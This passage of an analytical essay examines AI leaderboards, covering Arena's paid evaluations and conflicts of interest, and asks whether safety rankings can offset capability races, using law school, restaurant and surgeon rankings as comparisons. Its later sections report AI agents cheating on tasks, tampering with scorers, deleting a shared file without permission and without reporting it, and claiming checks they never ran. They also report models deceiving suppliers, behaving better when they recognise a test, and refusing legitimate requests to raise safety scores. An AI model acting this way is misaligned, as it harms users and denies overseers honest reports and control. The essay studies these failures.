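| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.07 | Five-sixths |

The ranking removes the same amount of safety work in both rows, but a developer that gains less from safety starts with less of it, so it loses a larger share. The link between rankings and neglected safety is therefore stronger because outsiders bear much of the harm, though only for work that competes with climbing the leaderboard. Voters have a more direct interest in the policies that horse-race coverage leaves out than developers have in safety.

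### How Arena makes its money

*U.S. News & World Report*, the magazine that ranks American universities, built its rankings business by selling magazines and guidebooks to readers, and from 2003 it also charged for full access to its website. Arena's leaderboard is free to read, and the company earns its income by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses that use AI.

The researchers behind the leaderboard announced in April 2025 that they were starting a company. LMArena said at the time that they had not fully worked out the business model but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. It launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, that September. According to LMArena, customers get a detailed evaluation based on users' feedback, samples of that feedback, and a guaranteed delivery time. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral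 benchmark* (2026), a summary of an interview with Angelopoulos, compares the service to a "full body scan" of a model, with separate results for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions.

The business grew very quickly. The table combines figures from Bort (2026), in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026):

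| Date | Money raised | Company's valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | None announced | No new valuation | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | More than $100 million |

Annualised revenue projects a short period's income over a full year, so it is not what Arena earned in the previous twelve months. Constantin adds that, as Angelopoulos acknowledges, the income depends on customer usage and is not recurring. If developers tested fewer models, Arena's revenue could fall quickly. Investors in October nevertheless valued the company at about 31 times its annualised revenue in June, which makes sense only if they expect it to grow a lot.

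Other leaderboards have the same kind of customer. *Design Arena*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that the leaderboard of that name reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026. Most of it came from a few large customers, chiefly leading AI developers that paid for private evaluations and data on users' preferences. A buyer who distrusts Arena because of its income may find the same problem with a competing leaderboard.

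### The case for and against a conflict of interest

Arena has promised since it became a company that its leaderboard will "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". When it launched its paid service, it also committed to evaluating all models by the same method, reserving a sizeable share of comparisons for public and open-source models, keeping important datasets public, and offering flexible prices to non-profit organisations and teams with open-weight models.

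According to TBPN Digest, Angelopoulos said that accepting even a nine-figure payment for first place would destroy the reason anyone values the company. That is a convincing reason to think Arena would refuse an outright bribe. A payment of $100 million would be about 3% of its October valuation, and a false rank would be hard to hide from people who can try the model and look at other leaderboards. There is no public evidence that Arena has ever sold a rank. It also published the comparisons that embarrassed Meta over Llama 4, though it did so five months before it had a paid service.

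A conflict of interest could also influence Arena more subtly, through its choice of rules. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 ranked public models, and warns that this overlap looks like a conflict even if the scoring is sound. Arena also keeps private scores secret and sets no fixed limit on the number of private versions, which makes private testing more attractive to developers.

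LMArena says it began testing models for developers in March 2024, long before it charged for the tests, so money can't explain where that policy came from. Arena also has a legitimate reason to keep the policy. If every disappointing early version embarrassed its developer publicly, developers might stop testing there, and users would lose a chance to influence models before release. But Arena now has a financial reason too, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters.

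Arena lets any developer enter as many versions as capacity allows, but charging for thorough testing makes that rule less equal. Flexible prices help small teams, but a large developer can still afford more attempts and more data on what voters like. Both can improve its rank, so Arena is partly selling some developers an advantage on its own leaderboard.

Arena also benefits when developers care more about the race. LMArena (2026), explaining why it had raised money in January, wrote that greater competition among AI laboratories had created "a critical need" for evaluations. Newspapers have a similar interest in a close election. Arena would have this interest even if its ranking were perfectly fair. The interest matters more for safety than the risk of a biased ranking, because an operator has little financial reason to play down small differences in rank.

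Arena's investors are another possible source of conflict. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* asks how the company can stay neutral when the companies it ranks are also its backers. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla co-led the October round. Lightspeed had previously invested in Anthropic, and Khosla in OpenAI, so each firm could gain from a favourable ranking of that developer, but would lose if Arena's reputation collapsed.

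Researchers could look for bias by comparing a developer's Arena rank with its results on unrelated tests, before and after it became a customer. Arena would have to publish a list of its customers and their contract dates to make this possible. Without that list, the strongest argument against Arena is that its rules favour developers who can test the most, whatever Arena's motive.

### The law school rankings

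Law schools compete for applicants every year, and no school wins for good. Like developers, they can change what they offer to suit a ranking formula. *U.S. News* has ranked them annually since 1990. Starting with its 1992 rankings, it gave every accredited law school a position, but it listed only the top 25 or 50 schools in other professional fields.

*Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007) studied the effects of rankings through 140 in-depth interviews, averaging 45 minutes, with law school administrators, teachers and staff. The two sociologists also visited seven schools, spoke briefly with 93 prospective students, and analysed admissions statistics. They continued the research for years, and GSRA (2016) reports that their book, *Engines of Anxiety*, draws on more than 200 interviews, all anonymous so that people would speak openly about gaming the rankings.

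Most administrators disliked the rankings but responded to them anyway. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes reactions to a new list that ranged from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear of dismissal. The administrators believed that applicants, employers and former students paid attention to rank. Admissions data showed they were right about applicants, since a school's rank had a significant effect on how many people applied, how many of the strongest students applied, and how many admitted students enrolled. Research on AI leaderboards still lacks similar evidence that rank itself brings in customers.

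Schools moved money towards whatever the formula counted. *U.S. News* surveyed people about each school's reputation, so schools spent more on marketing to those who might fill in the survey. The formula also counted students' test scores, so schools offered more merit scholarships to applicants who would raise them. Many administrators doubted that this was a good use of the money. Sauder and Espeland found that admissions and careers staff had to spend more of their effort managing the rankings, and that other kinds of expertise became less valued.

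Some schools also improved their figures by changing who or what they counted. A school could admit students with low test scores part-time, because *U.S. News* at first used only full-time students' scores. It could also raise its employment rate by hiring its own graduates for short-term jobs. Meta did something comparable when it entered a version of Llama 4 that the public couldn't download. In each case, the published figure measured something other than what most people would assume.

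The study has limits. Administrators may blame a ranking for decisions they would have made anyway, and the Law School Admission Council, whose members are law schools, paid for the research. A minority of interviewees thought rankings had improved schools and given students useful information. The two examples of spending that administrators mentioned most consistently also concern what received the money. To show that leaderboards harm safety work, a similar study of AI developers would also have to identify what lost funding.

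Sauder told the Obermann Center (2013), a research centre at the University of Iowa, that schools did not take the rankings seriously until the mid-1990s, although *U.S. News* began publishing them in the 1980s. AI developers responded to Arena much faster. By early 2025, less than two years after it opened, Meta was testing 27 private versions of a model there.

### What several rankings change

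Several publications rank business schools, including *Business Week* and the *Financial Times*, and no single ranking dominates. In 30 interviews, Sauder and Espeland found that business schools also redirected money and gamed their rankings, but some of the worst effects were weaker. Deans said that a small change in one ranking mattered less, that they had more control over their school's reputation, and that outsiders were somewhat more sceptical of the results.

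AI developers are closer to the business schools' situation, because a developer that falls on Arena may rise on Artificial Analysis's index in the same week. Having many leaderboards probably weakens the link between any single rank and money. It does little to prevent gaming, and it makes spin easier, since business school deans had more control over their reputation partly because they could choose from several results. The comparison is rough because business schools also differ from law schools in other ways, but it is the best available evidence on how the number of rankings matters.

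### The withdrawals of 2022–23

In November 2022, Yale Law School, which *U.S. News* had long ranked first, said it would stop supplying data for the ranking. Harvard followed the same day, and dozens of other law schools over the next few months. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, called the rankings "profoundly flawed" and said they discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving need-based financial aid. Her complaint about aid fits what Sauder and Espeland had found about merit scholarships fifteen years earlier.

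*U.S. News* kept ranking the schools that had withdrawn, using data that accredited law schools have to publish. But it also changed its formula to give less weight to reputation surveys and more to graduates' employment and bar exam results. It also gave full credit for long-term fellowships that schools funded for their own graduates. In the next ranking, published in May 2023, Yale shared first place with Stanford.

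The schools that led the protest risked little, because few applicants needed the ranking to know that Yale was a good law school. Even together, they could not end the ranking, and the changes to it did not satisfy all its critics. Sag (2024), in *Forward-Looking Academic Impact Rankings for U.S. Law Schools*, still objects to its subjective reputation surveys and would rather use data on how often other scholars cite a school's research. But he thinks abolishing rankings would be a mistake, because students and others need some way to compare more than 190 schools.

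AI developers could not easily leave Arena's rankings either, because they can't stop it from testing their public models. But they have another kind of influence because they pay for Arena's evaluations. If several of the largest customers refused to buy more tests until Arena published how many private versions it had tested for each score, Arena would have a strong reason to agree. They could also use this influence to keep those numbers secret.

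## Can public rankings of safety pull the other way?

A public ranking of safety can give companies a reason to behave better, but it can also lead them to improve the score without improving anything else. There is evidence of both outside AI. In AI, a ranking of transparency has led developers to publish more about their models, but there is no well-documented case of a ranking that made a developer's models or its testing safer. Rankings of how models behave are very new, and they sometimes give the same model very different results.

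### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade for hygiene to display in the window. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, with 90 or more earning an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. The county already inspected restaurants, but now people could see the result before they walked in.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared cities in the county that chose to make restaurants display their grade cards with cities that left it voluntary. Inspection scores rose by about 5% where display was compulsory, and they also rose where it was voluntary. Customers paid attention to the cards, and revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, but fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.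 Diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the kitchens themselves had become cleaner.

The health result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used fuller data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards arrived. Illness was therefore likely to fall anyway, and it fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

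Inspection scores did rise, but inspectors have some discretion, and after the reform many scores bunched at or just above 90. Some of the improvement was probably real, since owners had money at stake and knew how to keep a kitchen clean. But the evidence that the grades changed how restaurants behaved is weaker than their reputation suggests.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in 1990 and later added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that New York's adjusted rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

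A surgeon can also lower a death rate by turning away the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 10 very ill ones, of whom 12% die. The overall death rate is 3%. If the surgeon refuses the very ill patients, it falls to 2%, although nobody has received better care. The adjustment for illness is meant to remove this advantage, but a surgeon who examines a patient can learn things that aren't in the state's records. In Schneider and Epstein's (1996) survey of Pennsylvania doctors, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients.

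Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by following elderly patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals have little control over who has a heart attack, even though they can choose whom to operate on. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania between 1987 and 1994 with changes in other states.

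After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before. Their hospital costs in the year before surgery, a rough measure of how ill they were, fell by about 4–5% relative to other states. Patients also went to hospitals better suited to their needs. But treatment became more expensive, and sicker heart-attack patients had worse outcomes. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

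The two schemes differ most in who chose the cases. Inspectors looked at the kitchen the restaurant actually used, while surgeons could change which patients counted towards their score. Restaurant grades also depended on things an owner could fix directly, such as dirty surfaces and warm refrigerators, whereas a death rate depends partly on the patients. Diners also had a personal reason to care about the grade, because they might fall ill.

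An AI developer could do as the surgeons did and train its model to refuse difficult or ambiguous requests. If a safety test counts only harmful actions, a model that refuses more will score better, even if many of the requests it refuses are legitimate. A ranking can discourage this by also counting unnecessary refusals. Developers can't choose their cases so easily if the tasks come from real users or if an outside tester keeps the tasks secret, and the newest AI safety rankings use both methods.

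### Arena's Alignment Index

In October 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. Grok 4.7 scored 82.7, which put it third when counting only each developer's top model. Newer generations did better than older ones, but even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

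The failures happened in real sessions, during work that people wanted done, so the index partly reflects what a customer is likely to experience. The drawback is that ordinary work may rarely put a model under the kind of pressure that leads to serious misconduct.

Arena published a second safety ranking on 3 December, this one measuring how often agents carry out dangerous requests. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models in an environment without internet access. Other AI models then judged whether the agent had helped.

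On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, complied least often, at 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash most often, at 44.2%. Over five attempts at each request, M3.1 Flash carried out 68.3% of the requests at least once. If its five answers had been independent, the figure would have been about 95%, so it must have refused some requests quite consistently.

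The test also shows why the definition of a refusal matters. Agents that began by using a tool went on to comply in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, the agent took some action before eventually refusing. A ranking based only on the final answer would miss those actions.

### Gray Swan's test for cheating

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes 17 benchmarks on topics such as help with biological weapons, flattery and manipulative design. Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the questions private to prevent contamination. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

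According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent asked to free space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

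InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports how often each model cheated: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each, Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the exact order near the top is uncertain. The gap between the leading models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

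Grok 4.7 can do well on Arena's index and badly on Gray Swan's test without either result being wrong. Suppose an agent can gain by cheating in one session out of 20. An agent that cheats in half of those sessions will cheat in 2.5% of all its sessions, and one that cheats in 4% of them will cheat in 0.2%. Both figures look small in an index of everyday use, although the first agent cheats more than 12 times as often. Arena's index is a better guide to how often users run into trouble, while Gray Swan's test is a better guide to what an agent will do when it can gain by cheating.

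The first may be enough for a buyer who wants help with routine documents. A company that plans to give an agent unsupervised access to valuable systems should give more weight to the second, because the rare occasions could do it the most harm. So should anyone worried about losing control of much more capable AI.

Gray Swan has its own conflicts of interest. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflicts policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Arena does. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test. These facts are not evidence of bias, and Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment. But because the questions are secret, outsiders have to trust its judgement about what counts as cheating.

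### How narrow the measures are

A good result on one safety test often goes with a poor result on another:

| Model | Good result | Poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Third among developers' leading models on Arena's Alignment Index | Cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's runs |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Second-lowest of 15 models for carrying out dangerous requests, at 8.4% | 64.7% chance that at least one of 15 prompt-injection attacks succeeds |
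| Claude Opus 5.5 | Cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs | Invented price histories to deceive suppliers in a business simulation |

In the business simulation, Vending-Bench, a model gets $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and Claude Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. Each model ran the business alone only six times, so these are examples of what the models can do rather than estimates of how often they do it.

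A single combined score would hide these differences, but reporting each test separately lets a developer advertise the one it wins, as Google did with capability rankings for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's model reports are a reasonable compromise because they put all of a model's results on one page.

A ranking can also make a poor result look good. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A ranking of the five would still have put one of them first. Los Angeles avoided this problem by grading restaurants against a fixed standard, so it was possible for every restaurant to get an A, or for none to get one.

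### Grades for whole companies

The AI Safety Index grades developers rather than models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, publishes the index and asks independent experts to assign the grades. They consider six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

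In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety. The grades came out months before Grok 4.7, so xAI's D is not evidence of how that model scored on either test. A company could also earn a poor grade for weak policies while selling a well-behaved model, or the reverse.

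A company grade can cover things that a behavioural test can't, such as whether staff can report concerns safely. That makes it more relevant to the claim that rankings lead developers to neglect safety work, which is about what developers do. But much of the evidence consists of published policies and companies' own answers, and writing a good policy is easier than following it. The grades also depend heavily on the experts' judgement, as restaurant grades did on the inspectors'. A developer that disagrees with the institute's views on existential risk can dismiss a low grade more easily than a finding that its agent deleted someone's files.

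### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety ranking can counteract a capability ranking only if the two reward different work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of several dozen models a single capability score, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and measured how closely results on various safety benchmarks followed that score. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8. A developer could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score simply by building a more capable model and then present the higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

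Such a test can still be useful despite a high correlation, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may well be safer to use. But it gives developers little incentive to do safety work beyond what they would already do to climb an ordinary leaderboard.

Newer tests look better in this respect. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering honesty, resistance to manipulation, acceptance of human control and other behaviour under pressure. They cite results from the MASK benchmark showing that honesty does not rise with general capability. Their own scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66 on a five-point scale. Mistral's largest model came last, behind its small and medium ones, which would be surprising if the test mainly measured ability. But GPT-5.2 outscored GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 3.0 Pro outscored Gemini 3.0 Flash.

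Models that did well on one kind of behaviour in this study tended to do well on the others. This suggests that a broad test can measure something general, despite the contradictions between Arena and Gray Swan. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored all the answers, and Claude models took the first two places, but Petrova and Burden found negligible favouritism. The judge's scores also correlated strongly with those of human raters (0.84). The judge and the raters agreed much less on which failures had occurred, so the ranking is more reliable than the reasons given for a model's poor result.

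Another rough check is to compare Arena's Alignment Index with its *Coding Index* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol topped the Alignment Index in October, but its best entry on the Coding Index of 22 November was 13th, and Grok 4.7 was outside the top 15. Several of the models above GPT-6.1 Sol were newer, and the Coding Index counts a model more than once if it runs at different effort levels. Claude Opus 5.5 was near the top of both tables. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, but the Alignment Index is clearly not just a copy of the coding table.

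### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being evaluated, even if its developer never intended this. This differs from the surgeons' case, because they could choose healthier patients but could not operate more carefully only on the patients whose outcomes counted.

Models' ability to recognise tests could reverse a safety ranking. Suppose two models would both cheat in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when they recognise a test. If the first recognises 92% of tests and the second recognises half, the first will cheat in 0.8% of test runs and the second in 5%. The first would appear to cheat less than a sixth as often, although customers would see both cheat at the same rate.

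Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, showed more signs of knowing when it was in an evaluation. The model may really cheat very little, but its score alone can't show that. A model can also improve on one kind of dishonesty while getting worse on another. OpenAI found that in two of its tests, its GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception".

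Testers can make their tests harder for models to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Arena's Alignment Index largely avoids the problem by using real sessions, a strong reason to keep it alongside tests like Gray Swan's. If a model behaves well in staged tests and badly in comparable real work, one likely explanation is that it recognised the tests.

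Training can cause a similar distortion even when a model doesn't recognise the test. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. A popular safety ranking would make this worse by giving developers a reason to train on scenarios like those in the tests. Keeping the questions private is only a partial defence, as it is for tests of ability.

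### Whether developers respond

Developers have responded most clearly to Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores them on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, including their data, computing power and risk testing. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second round, Stanford asked developers to submit reports about themselves, and the 14 that did disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Because they published this information as part of the index's own process, the index very probably caused much of the disclosure.

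In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell back to about 40, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Stanford had made the questions harder and changed the group of companies, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Publishing test results is part of safety work, but many of the index's questions have little to do with safety, and a developer can answer them all without making its models any safer.

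Evidence on whether developers act on safety findings in general is discouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, universities and other outside groups from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk in particular models or developers. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response that the company linked to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

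Developers may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so the true response rate could be higher. Most findings also lack the direct comparison with competitors that gives a ranking its force. Kolter hopes that Gray Swan's tracker will start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety as well as ability. The first press reports treated it as a race. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, put OpenAI's and Anthropic's lead in the headline, much as a political reporter would with a poll.

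The effect of that publicity probably depends on who is harmed by the behaviour being ranked. A business that might lose its own files has good reason to avoid an agent that cheats half the time, just as diners had reason to avoid a dirty kitchen. Safeguards against biological weapons mostly protect people other than the buyer, so a developer that ranked poorly on them would lose fewer sales unless governments, insurers or large buyers set a minimum score. In the multitask model, a safety ranking raises the reward for the safety work it measures, but it could draw effort away from safety work that nobody ranks.

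Gray Swan's tracker and Arena's index are too recent to have affected a finished model. Grok 4.7's successor will be an early test. If it cheats much less in Gray Swan's scenarios, researchers should check whether it also cheats less in unfamiliar ones, since xAI could have trained it on tasks like Gray Swan's. They should also check whether it refuses legitimate work more often.

Arena's ranking of models on dangerous requests could allow a better comparison. It covers only open-weight models so far, but Arena plans to test proprietary ones by the same method. Jin and Leslie had a comparison group because cities in Los Angeles County made restaurant grades compulsory at different times. Researchers could make a similar comparison by privately testing both kinds of model now and once more before Arena publishes the proprietary scores. If the open-weight models improved faster while only they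 were publicly ranked, that would be some evidence that the ranking had changed what their developers did.
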